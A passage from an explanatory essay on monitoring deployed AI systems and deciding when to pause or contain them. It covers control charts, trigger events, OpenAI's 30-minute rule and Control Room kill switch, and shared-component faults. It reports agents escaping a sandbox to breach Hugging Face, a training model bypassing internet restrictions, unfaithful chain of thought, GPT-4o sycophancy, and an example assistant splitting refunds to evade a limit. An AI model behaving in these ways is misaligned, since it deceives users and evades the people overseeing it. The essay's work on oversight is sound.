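To have no more than one false alarm a year, the retailer would have to raise its daily boundary from 10 to 13. At a doubled error rate, the count reaches 13 on only 21% of days, so the average delay is nearly five days, compared with just under three days for the CUSUM. The difference is small for a severe fault. If the error rate jumps to 4%, the count reaches 13 on the first day about 96% of the time.

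An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives the most weight to recent results. The retailer might combine 20% of today's error rate with 80% of yesterday's average, so each day's influence shrinks by a fifth every day. Like the CUSUM, an EWMA chart is more sensitive than a Shewhart chart to small and moderate changes, as *Exponentially weighted moving average—Moving average charts for monitoring the process mean* explains.

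The CUSUM doesn't always perform best in practice. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated several charts and found that the EWMA gave feedback significantly earlier than two kinds of CUSUM and was easier to interpret. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* summarises a comparison by Neuburger and colleagues, who instead stressed how quickly the CUSUM detects rises in adverse events. The theorems about the CUSUM assume a fault of the size it was designed for, so an operator who expects faults of other sizes should simulate alternative charts on its own data.

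### Changes that do no harm

A chart can correctly detect a change that is still acceptable. If the retailer's error rate rises to 1.5%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.1 raises an alarm after about nine days on average, although the retailer tolerates rates up to 2%. Charts that track only the inputs, such as charts of the population stability index, are even more prone to such alarms.

The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks the average error rate since launch. It raises the alarm only when an anytime-valid lower bound on that average exceeds the tolerance margin plus an upper bound on the baseline rate. The bounds allow for uncertainty in both measurements.

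The monitor combines a few human labels with many labels from an automatic grader. Suppose the retailer's grader flags 2.6% of all conversations, but in the sample that people also read, it flags 0.6 percentage points more than they do. The estimated error rate is then 2.0%. On average, the human labels correct the grader's bias however bad the grader is, and a good grader reduces the random variation in the estimate. The monitor can also give less weight to a grader whose past judgments have been poor.

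In one experiment, a small language model answered questions from five benchmarks, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model had failed. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, and a monitor using only the human labels at around step 530. With the strongest grader, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. These delays are long, even though the researchers allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%.

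Averaging since launch has the same problem with late faults as the original ratio test. If the retailer's error rate jumps from 1% to 4% after 30 good days, the average since launch takes another 15 days to pass 2%, even without allowing for sampling error. After a good year, it takes six months. If the error rate rises to exactly 2%, the average never reaches 2%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately look for persistent decline rather than momentary violations, but an operator who wants to catch late faults would have to restart the average regularly and allow for the extra false alarms.

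### Systems that adapt while they run

Some models adjust themselves to new inputs during use, without correct answers to learn from. This can postpone a decline in performance, but it can also ruin the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor such models without new labels, using the model's own uncertainty.

Suppose 30% of an adapting model's recent predictions are uncertain. In the labelled data from before release, 10% of predictions were uncertain but correct. If that share has stayed the same, about 20% of the recent predictions are both uncertain and wrong, so the error rate is at least about 20%. This lower limit still holds if the share of uncertain but correct predictions has grown by no more than the share of confident mistakes.

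The researchers calibrated the monitor on 1,000 labelled examples and tolerated a rise of five percentage points in classification error. It raised no alarm on ordinary images or on satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. With heavy noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. In another test, the researchers made a model adapt too fast, until it assigned every image to the same class. The monitor detected this collapse shortly afterwards, although it relied on the failed model's outputs.

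The alarm worked less well with methods that adapt only a model's last layer. The uncertainty score became so uninformative that the alarm failed even under severe noise, and the researchers had to replace the score with another measure. An operator has to collect labels to tell whether the necessary assumption holds. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that did not adapt, with gradually increasing image noise, it raised no alarm in the period they studied. Their own monitor, which used one human label per step, did raise an alarm. Even a small supply of human labels therefore seems worth paying for.

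### Monitoring which loans, and not how many

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates two kinds of change in models that predict whether borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and early repayments rise across the portfolio. The bank then has to adjust its overall forecast, but the model may still be right about which borrowers are most likely to repay early.

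Xu's monitor takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and tests only which loans were repaid early. Suppose the model gives loan A four times the odds of loan B, and exactly one of the two is repaid early. If the model is right, the chance that it was A is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A wave of refinancing that triples both odds leaves this chance at 12/(12 + 3), or 80%. If the scores have become less informative and the true odds differ only by a factor of two, the chance falls to 67%. Xu measures this change with a slope, which is 1 when the odds differ between loans as much as the model predicts and 0 when differences in scores are unrelated to which loans are repaid early.

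Xu simulated 4,000 loans a month over 144 months, with a change in month 49, and ran each setting 400 times. When only the overall level of repayments changed, the slope monitor raised no alarms, while a CUSUM on the model's scores raised one in about 81% of runs. But when the slope fell to 0.55, below the tolerated 0.646, the slope monitor's median delay was 45 months, compared with 16 for the CUSUM. The slope monitor missed Xu's preregistered target of a delay at most half that of the best competing monitor. The CUSUM also raised an alarm in 98.5% of runs when the slope fell only to 0.85, so part of its speed came from reacting to changes that Xu considered acceptable.

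Real loan records from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, show how much the starting point matters. Xu applied two versions of the slope test to a model that nobody had updated since 2003. The version that started once, in January 2004, stayed below its threshold of 20 through the end of 2015. The version that added a new start every month crossed the same threshold in March 2005. At that threshold, the second version is guaranteed an average of only 20 months between false alarms, and it raised an alarm in about half of the simulated 144-month runs with the slope held at the edge of tolerance. However, on the real data it also crossed a higher threshold in the same month. Xu had set that threshold to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, so the March 2005 alarm is unlikely to be due to chance.

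### Weighing delay against false alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay in detecting a real fault. For the retailer, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.2 days of delay. To choose a threshold, the retailer can add up the harm from needless pauses and from delay. As before, each day of needless pause, and each day at the doubled error rate, misinforms 100 more customers than the alternative would. The table assumes one real fault a year and needless pauses of one day each.

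| One false alarm every | Threshold | Average delay | Extra customers misinformed by needless pauses, per year | By late detection, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 3.7 | 1.5 days | 1,200 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Year | 6.1 | 2.8 days | 100 | 280 | 380 |
| 10 years | 8.4 | 3.9 days | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| 400 years | 12.1 | 5.8 days | 0 | 580 | 580 |

The lowest total is about 360, at one false alarm every two years, but any interval between one and ten years is almost as good, so the retailer doesn't need precise cost estimates. If each day of the fault did ten times as much damage, the best setting would move to about five false alarms a year. Schirmer and colleagues similarly note that their own monitor's delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm, and they suggest controlling the average run length there instead of the lifetime probability.

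The retailer can also shorten the delay by paying for more audits. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations a day instead of 500, the threshold for one false alarm a year rises slightly, to 6.8, but the average delay falls to about a day and a half.

All these delays apply only if the operator is already counting the right thing. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support, or about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method, which looks for growing topics without a list prepared in advance, could have detected the increase by October 2024, five months after the release. The model's behaviour was not widely discussed in public until April 2025, eleven months after the release, when OpenAI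 withdrew the sycophantic update. However, the researchers designed their method after the fact, Reddit users are not typical of all users, and a post about emotional attachment is not proof of harm.

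## Events that call for an immediate pause, and how the system is contained

The retailer's CUSUM takes almost three days on average to detect a doubled error rate. That delay is acceptable when most errors make a customer lose an hour or a small refund, but not when the assistant is sending customers' addresses to strangers. For harms like this, the retailer needs a list of trigger events, each of which calls for a pause the first time it happens.

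### Why one event can be enough

Suppose that on day 15 the reviewers find a conversation in which the assistant gave one customer's address to another. The assistant may not have become worse, even though the reviewers found no such case in the 7,000 baseline conversations. The baseline is compatible with a disclosure rate of up to 3/7,000. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one disclosure among a day's 500 audited conversations is 1 − (1 − 3/7,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 19%.

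The retailer can also test for a change without assuming a particular rate. If reviewers have found one disclosure in 15 days and the rate has not changed, the disclosure is equally likely to have happened on any of those days. The chance that it happened on the most recent day is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, which is not significant at the 5% level. A disclosure after 19 clean days would just reach that level, although it would not harm the customer any more.

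The reason to pause is the severity of the failure. One confirmed disclosure proves that the assistant can open the wrong account and that no safeguard reliably stops it from passing on what it finds. The fault puts the next customer at risk whether it is a day old or dates from the launch.

### Harm per hour and the cost of a pause

Staff often have to decide before they know whether a report is true. Let p be the probability that the fault is real and still present, h the extra harm that a real fault would do per hour, c the cost of pausing for an hour, and t the number of hours staff need to find out. If the assistant keeps running during the investigation, the expected harm is p × h × t. A pause of the same length costs c × t. The retailer should pause if

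p × h × t > c × t, or p > c/h.

The assistant handles about 833 conversations an hour. Sending them to phone agents raises the share of customers who are misinformed from 1% to 1.5%, or about four more customers an hour. Suppose the retailer considers one leaked address as bad as 100 wrong answers, and a real fault would leak an address in 1% of conversations. An hour of the fault would then do as much harm as 833 wrong answers, so a pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 0.5%. If a real fault would leak addresses in only 0.04% of conversations, the chance has to be above about 12%. If six in seven alarms are false, an alarm means a 14% chance of a real fault, which is enough to justify a pause in both cases.

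By the same calculation, a single wrong answer about a refund should not stop the assistant. A fault that doubled the serious error rate would misinform about eight more customers an hour, so p would have to exceed 50% to justify a pause. One wrong answer hardly changes p, because the assistant gives about 200 a day even when it is working properly.

Whether to pause before investigating depends partly on how long the investigation will take, because pausing interrupts open conversations. If a conversation lasts ten minutes, about 140 are open at any moment, and cutting them all off might do as much harm as 28 wrong answers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant is leaking addresses in 1% of conversations. After subtracting the hourly harm of the pause itself, pausing then prevents, on average, harm equal to about 37 wrong answers an hour, so it makes up for the interruption after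 45 minutes. Staff should therefore check the report first if they can do so in five minutes, but pause first if they must wait for an engineer to arrive.

Harm per hour also depends on the number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on its April 2025 update, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Even if each of them used it only once a week, about three million people would use it per hour on average, and a harm affecting one in a million of them would occur about three times an hour.

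The retailer has to judge how many wrong answers are as bad as one leaked address, because nobody can measure it. It will judge better in a calm meeting than at three in the morning while complaints are coming in, so it should decide beforehand and give staff a list of events that call for an immediate pause.

### Which events belong on the list

*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a response plan by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Developers first work out how a deployed model could cause harm, then define "triggers" that signal a possible incident. These triggers are broader than the trigger events discussed here and include, for example, unusual usage patterns, which would normally justify an alert before a pause. Neilon recommends ranking incidents by impact and urgency, since they don't all need the same response.

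Five kinds of event are serious enough to pause at least part of a system at once:

| Trigger event | Example at the retailer | Why one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | A heater that the assistant wrongly called safe burns a customer | Other owners may get the same advice |
| Unauthorised access | The assistant opens an account unrelated to the conversation | A permission check has failed |
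| Data exposure | The assistant sends one customer's address to another | Nobody can take the address back |
| Attempt to defeat a safeguard | The assistant splits a refund above its limit into several small ones | It may get around other limits too |
| Loss of monitoring | The tool log stops recording | Staff can no longer see the other events |

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI monitors its own research for a similar list of events: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

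The cause of an injury is often uncertain. The customer may have ignored the instructions, and finding out could take weeks. In the meantime, the retailer can stop the assistant from answering questions about product safety. This causes little disruption because staff can take those calls.

An attempt by the assistant itself to defeat a safeguard should trigger an immediate pause, even if another safeguard blocks it, because the next attempt may succeed. Customers' attempts should not count. Customers will try every day to trick the assistant into giving refunds, and if each attempt triggered a pause, anyone could shut down the service by typing a sentence.

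Loss of monitoring is easy to overlook because a broken log records no forbidden refunds, just like the log of a system that is working properly. The retailer can have the log send a signal every minute and treat a missing signal as an event that calls for an immediate pause. A day's backlog in the human audit is less urgent, as long as the automatic search for severe harms still works.

The wording of a rule also matters to the person on the night shift. She can recognise "the assistant sends one customer's personal data to another customer" in a log, but "the assistant behaves unsafely" would leave her to decide what the rule means.

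### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026, a month after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rule covers training runs and evaluations in which models use tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's models from that year. OpenAI also requires the monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model, uses tools in any other work. The rule was written for research and did not cover the public version of ChatGPT.

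When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags the activity. The teams then have 30 minutes to investigate, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine in that time that the flag is a false positive. An hour can therefore pass between the flag and the pause even if everyone meets both limits.

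OpenAI's rule stops the activity unless staff can show that nothing is wrong, whereas under an ordinary significance test a system keeps running until there is significant evidence that something is wrong. This shift in the burden of proof affects only flags that are still unclear after 30 minutes.

Suppose that 14 of 100 flags are real. Within half an hour, staff confirm seven of these and rule out 60 of the 86 false ones. That leaves 33 unclear flags, of which seven are real. OpenAI's rule calls for a pause on all 33, which stops seven more real faults but also causes 26 needless pauses. About 21% of the unclear flags are real, well above the 12% that would justify a pause even for the retailer's less frequent leak. A team that kept the system running in unclear cases would miss half of the real faults.

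How people interpret "conclusively" matters because a pause delays expensive work, which gives researchers who want to finish a run a reason to accept that a flag is a false positive. The retailer could guard against this by requiring whoever clears a flag to record what caused it, such as a colleague using a test account. "Nothing else looks wrong" would not be an acceptable reason.

An incident the following month showed how the rule could fail. A model in a training run reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. According to Business Today, an Indian magazine, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff didn't manually stop the run until about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged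 the alert. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

That is five times the limit in the August rule. If staff have to act to pause the system, any confusion leaves it running, and the burden of proof again falls on whoever wants to pause it. A timer would avoid this by stopping the run after 30 minutes unless a named person had cleared the flag.

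### What the monitoring costs and what it can miss

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, though the figure varies between workloads. The overall increase depends on how much of its models' work the company monitors. If it monitored half, its total use would rise by about 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share it monitors, and that a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

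A similar overhead of 20% could be cheap for the retailer. If running the assistant costs $1,000 a day, monitoring would add $200. Its human reviewers need about 17 hours a day to read 500 conversations at two minutes each. However, the 20% doesn't include on-call wages or the cost of needless pauses.

OpenAI's monitoring system is expensive partly because it checks the same activity several times. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they work. Small classifiers called activation probes examine a model's internal activity, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent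 reconstructs what happened.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to further review. Without this sample, it could not measure what the probes miss. Activity from the most advanced training runs skips the probes and goes straight to the model that reviews reasoning and actions. That model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. In October 2026, OpenAI was moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Even with that schedule, an agent that misbehaved just after a check could continue for up to half an hour before the next one, in addition to the hour that the August limits allow.

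OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that incident, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

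Part of the monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. An operator can rely less on the reasoning by also defining trigger events as actions, such as opening an account, that a log records regardless of what the model wrote.

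### Containment from one session to the whole service

Once someone orders a pause, staff have to contain the fault so that it causes no further harm. They can suspend a single session, a tool, access for a group of users, a version of the system or the whole service. A narrower pause disrupts fewer people but is more likely to leave part of the fault active.

Suspending one session is the least disruptive form of containment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed failures that its evaluations had not covered. When OpenAI restored limited access, it added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. This works well when an agent might delete the user's own files, but badly when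 the harm falls on someone else, such as when a customer receives a stranger's address.

The retailer can also withdraw a tool or a permission. An assistant that can no longer open accounts can still explain the returns policy. Neilon likewise suggests disabling selected capabilities to reduce risk without a full shutdown.

Restricting user groups helps mainly against misuse. Neilon suggests blocking suspected abusers or, if nobody can identify them, admitting only users the developer has approved. Blocking the customer who received the address would achieve nothing, because the fault lies in the assistant. But if an update causes errors only in Spanish, the retailer can send Spanish-speaking customers to the phone line and keep the assistant for everyone else. Neilon also recommends limiting how often people can use a model, which gives the response team more time. This slows the harm but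 doesn't end it, so if the retailer halves the number of conversations, the assistant will still leak half as many addresses an hour.

Withdrawing a version affects everyone who uses it. A rollback cannot fix a fault that existed before the update, so staff who don't know where the fault came from may have to suspend the whole service.

Comparing harm and cost also shows how far to widen a pause. Suppose a third of conversations require the assistant to open an account, and the retailer has disabled the tool that does this. If the leaks came from somewhere else, such as a memory that carries details from one customer to the next, the other two thirds of conversations would still be dangerous. The same thresholds apply to them as before. If the fault would leak an address in 1% of conversations, the retailer should pause the rest too unless it is at least 99.5% sure that disabling the tool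 was enough. If the fault would leak an address in 0.04% of conversations, the retailer would need to be only about 88% sure.

Staff can rarely be that sure in the first hour, so for severe harms it is reasonable to pause widely and then restore whatever the investigation clears. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a whole class of research runs and then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. A pause of a few hours can come first because it is much milder than the shutdown Neilon calls a last resort, by which he means removing a model from the market or even deleting parts of it.

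### Stopping output with OpenAI's Control Room

Staff need to be able to enforce any level of containment even if the faulty system does not comply. OpenAI announced a tool for this on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room authorises and stops jobs. Every job that involves agents needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. Control Room gives each job a unique ID when researchers start it. The job sends this ID with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. After an instruction to stop, Control Room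 marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses the job's requests.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because they are few and uniform, while research code is scattered and changes often. The retailer could apply the same principle by enforcing its refund limit in the payment system rather than in the assistant's instructions, which the assistant may fail to follow. The payment system would then block any refund over the limit, whatever the assistant does.

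The 35-second delay comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which keeps the engines from overloading Control Room with requests. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. An incident can therefore last for hours despite a fast switch. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* connects the tool with the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September. Control Room would have helped with the failed automatic stop, but it could not by itself have settled whether the run should end. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site, a monitoring model can now send the stop instruction without waiting for a person.

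CIOL also notes that a terminated job may keep running without the model. For example, a script that an agent has already started can keep deleting files. Full containment also requires staff to cut the job's network connections and cancel its passwords. At the retailer, stopping the assistant would not stop 300 refunds that it had already placed in a payment queue.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests, which engineers call failing closed. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models in November and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. Control Room can only stop jobs that request its permission, so OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

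Failing closed makes the control service a new cause of outages. If a similar service at the retailer were available 99.9% of the time, its outages would stop a properly working assistant for almost nine hours a year, and about 37 more customers would be misinformed as a result. That harm is small enough to accept to ensure that the assistant never runs without a working off switch. A hospital that uses software to detect brain bleeds would have to consider how many bleeds its radiologists would miss without it, and might keep the software running with extra human checks while engineers repair the control service.

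Control Room covers research, and Raj reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models that serve the public. Control Room's performance is also hard to judge from outside. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not said how often it has used the system or how many interventions followed false alerts.

### Logs, unfinished tasks and dependent users

A pause can destroy the evidence needed to find the fault. If the retailer rolls back the assistant and clears its memory, investigators may be unable to work out why it opened the wrong account. Before changing anything that can wait, staff should copy the conversation, tool log, system prompt, policy documents and version numbers to storage the assistant cannot write to. They should not delay containment to do this, so the retailer needs to save most of these records routinely. The copies will contain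 the leaked address, so only the investigators should have access to them.

Pausing an AI system that takes actions can leave tasks half done. A retailer's assistant, for example, may have cancelled an order without refunding it, or approved a refund without recording it. If the customer then phones, an employee who sees no record of the refund may issue it again. The retailer needs a list of the tasks open at the time of the pause, with the last completed step of each, so that staff can finish or reverse them. It can also give every refund a unique number and have the payment system reject any number it has already paid.

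People who depend on the service need a substitute while it is paused. Neilon includes contingency plans for a backup service in the response to an incident. The retailer's phone line can serve as the backup only if it can handle 20,000 extra conversations a day. If it can handle only 5,000, the retailer might reserve it for customers with urgent problems, such as a dangerous product or a large missing refund, and ask the rest to leave a message. A notice that the assistant is paused would also keep people from trying again every few minutes.

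These preparations make pauses cheaper, so the retailer can justify pausing when a real fault is less likely. If good backup arrangements halve the hourly cost of a pause, the probability of a fault needed to justify one also halves.

### The GPT-4o rollback as a test case

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would have been hard to catch with trigger events, because the harm built up across many conversations. The A/B tests that favoured the update measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model that has learned to please users will score well on tests of user satisfaction, so a larger A/B test of the same kind would probably have made the company more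 confident in the wrong conclusion.

The expert testers' doubts were mostly about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. To withhold the update, OpenAI would have had to rely on these subjective impressions alone.

If the company had held the update back at that point, users would have kept the previous version of GPT-4o and the company would have lost only a few days. Even a 10% chance that the testers had noticed a real problem could have justified a delay to investigate. This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may have vague doubts about many releases that turn out well, and a rule that let any doubt block a launch could hold up useful improvements indefinitely.

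VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas after an update. A reply that encourages self-harm belongs on any list of trigger events. But with 500 million weekly users, earlier versions had probably given some replies like this too, so one example would call for urgent action without showing that the update was to blame. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have had to give the updated and previous versions the same prompts and compare how often each endorsed a dangerous idea.

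A practical rule for such faults would pause a release when testers have doubts. For example, if two testers independently reported the same concern, the release would wait until someone had measured it. OpenAI later moved in this direction by committing to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

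OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the rollback on about Tuesday, so some users had the new version for around five days. For about one of those days, OpenAI was already withdrawing it, and only the changed system prompt was limiting the harm. When an operator decides how early to act, it should include the harm expected during the rollback itself. It can shorten the rollback by keeping the old version ready to run and rehearsing the switch before each release.

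## How shared components decide how much must be paused

Staff who contain a fault in one product also have to ask which other products might have it. Suppose the retailer has added a gift adviser, a product review summariser, and a translator for its web pages. Customers see these as separate from the support assistant, but all four run on the same model. Some may also share a system prompt, a safety filter, a retrieval index (the store of documents a model searches), a set of servers, a network, or a sandbox (an isolated computer where an agent can run code).

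A shared component is a part that several systems depend on. A fault in one, which reliability engineers call a common-cause fault, can make several systems or safeguards fail together. Suppose the retailer's filter and its automatic grader each miss 1% of harmful answers. If their misses were independent, about one harmful answer in 10,000 would get past both. But if they run on the same model, and a tenth of each one's misses come from the same blind spot in that model, at least ten in 10,000 would get past both.

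### Why a pause may have to start wide

The argument for pausing more than the product that failed has four premises:

1. A harmful event shows that at least one component is faulty.
2. Until staff locate the fault, it could be in any component capable of producing the event.
3. Every product that uses a suspect component may therefore cause the same harm.
4. If the chance of this is high enough, running the product during the investigation does more expected harm than pausing it.

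The operator should therefore pause every product whose chance of carrying the fault is above its threshold, and restart each one once staff have cleared the components it uses.

For example, the support assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe. Staff think there is a 50% chance that the retrieval index contains a wrong safety note and a 30% chance that a misconfigured server is garbling answers. They put the chance of a fault at 10% for the model and 10% for the assistant's own system prompt. If only one component is faulty, the chance that a product has the fault is the sum of the chances for the components it uses.

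| Product | Suspect components it uses | At first | Index cleared | Index and model cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | All four | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gift adviser | Index, model | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Review summariser | Servers, model | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Translator | Model | 10% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose the retailer pauses any product with more than a 12% chance of carrying the fault, the threshold it used for the less frequent address leak. It pauses every product except the translator. But when staff rule out the index, the remaining components become more likely to be at fault, and the translator's chance of carrying the fault rises to 20%. The retailer then has to widen the pause to include the translator, which can happen whenever the initial pause is too narrow.

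If staff can rule out the model in ten minutes, they should probably do that first, even though it is not the most likely cause, because doing so removes all suspicion from the translator.

### Cost, lost service and vague suspicion

Most of the products in a wide pause may be sound. If the retailer paused the translator whenever the chance of a fault was 10%, nine in ten of those pauses would be unnecessary. The retailer can shorten them by investigating faster. If its logs record which model version, index and server produced each answer, staff can often rule out a component in minutes. Without those records, they have to work out which components produced the heater answer while all the suspect products are down.

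Pausing part of a shared system can disrupt other parts, and lost service can itself be harmful. OpenAI describes a disruption of about 30 minutes in which requests to several of its public models slowed down or failed. Some traffic to Codex, its programming agent, was also affected. The disruption was caused by an interaction between automated systems that allocate computing capacity to models, after a protective circuit breaker had paused some scheduling operations. GPT-4o mini was the worst affected of the major models. An operator should therefore rehearse pausing each shared component to find out what else stops. Where a product protects people, as brain-bleed software does, pausing it does more harm, so the threshold for pausing is higher.

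The objection about vague suspicion is harder to answer, because all products share something and a nervous manager can always imagine a connection. The retailer can require anyone who names a suspect component to write down how it could have caused the event and what check would clear it. "The index may contain an old safety note" meets this requirement, but "the AI may be unreliable" doesn't. Models are harder to clear because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a configuration file. Staff may have to leave a model under suspicion until they have determined whether every other component was at fault.

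### What pooled counts reveal and hide

A shared fault can be too small to notice in any one product. Suppose the retailer now has ten AI products that use the same safety filter, and reviewers audit 50 conversations a day from each. The filter makes a wrong decision in 1% of conversations, either passing a harmful answer or blocking a harmless one, so each product's daily sample contains an average of 0.5 filter errors. If an update doubles the error rate, the average rises to one, which would not seem unusual to anyone looking at a single product.

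The retailer could give each product its own daily boundary of four errors. While the filter is sound, at least one of the ten products would reach that boundary on about 1.6% of days. At the doubled error rate, this would rise to only about 16% of days, so on most days all ten would look normal.

If the retailer adds the counts together, a doubled error rate raises the expected number of errors in 500 conversations from five to ten. A pooled boundary of 11 causes false alarms on about 1.3% of days and detects the doubled rate on about 42%. Pooling therefore makes detection more than twice as likely, with slightly fewer false alarms.

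But pooling makes a fault harder to detect when it is in only one product. Suppose a change to the gift adviser makes it send text to the filter in the wrong format, and its filter error rate rises from 1% to 10%. The pooled rate rises only to 1.9%, still below the retailer's 2% limit. The pooled boundary catches this on about 35% of days, while the gift adviser's own boundary catches it on about 75%. The retailer can use both kinds of boundary, with false alarms on at most 2.9% of days.

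These figures again assume independent errors, which is less realistic with a shared filter, because a new slang word can raise the error rates of all ten products at once. The pooled rate can also rise when no component has changed, if a product with an unusually high normal error rate becomes popular. The retailer can avoid this by comparing each product with its own baseline and pooling the differences.

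A pooled alarm helps locate the cause only if the products differ in which components they share. When ten products all use the same filter and the same model, a rise in all ten could come from either. The retailer could make the two easier to tell apart by updating the filter for five products a week before the rest.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers Claude gave to the public. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the first was a routing bug that began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs on 5 August. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

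The second bug was a wrong setting on one type of server. From 25 August, it occasionally made several models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when new code for choosing the next piece of text exposed a hidden flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected other models.

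Each bug produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. The heater table would have been misleading here because it assumes one fault. An engineer who repaired the router and saw complaints continue could wrongly conclude that the repair had failed, or that the router had never been at fault. Ruling out one component also gives less evidence about the others when several may be faulty at once.

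The average rate of misrouted requests also understated how badly the routing bug affected some users. The rate was small for most of the period, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The retailer could have the same problem if one of its 20 servers were bad. If that server's serious error rate is 10% and the others' is 1%, the overall rate is 1.45%, and the weekly count reaches its boundary of 50 only slightly more than half the time. But if the logs record which server handled each of the 3,500 audited conversations, staff can count errors by server. They would expect about 17 from the bad server and fewer than two from each of the others. A weekly boundary of eight errors per server would almost certainly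 catch the bad one, and with 20 sound servers it would cause a false alarm about once in 100 weeks.

Anthropic kept Claude running while it corrected the routing and rolled back the faulty changes. That was defensible because the fault mostly made answers worse, and a pause would have deprived users of many good answers. If the misrouted requests had been exposing personal data, the same uncertainty about the cause would have been a reason to pause every affected model.

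### A stop that was too narrow

OpenAI's response to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident involved internal evaluations and training, and began with a narrow stop that failed. OpenAI's research agents worked in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, but they could install software from a package service that the company hosted. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many workloads shared a credential for this service.

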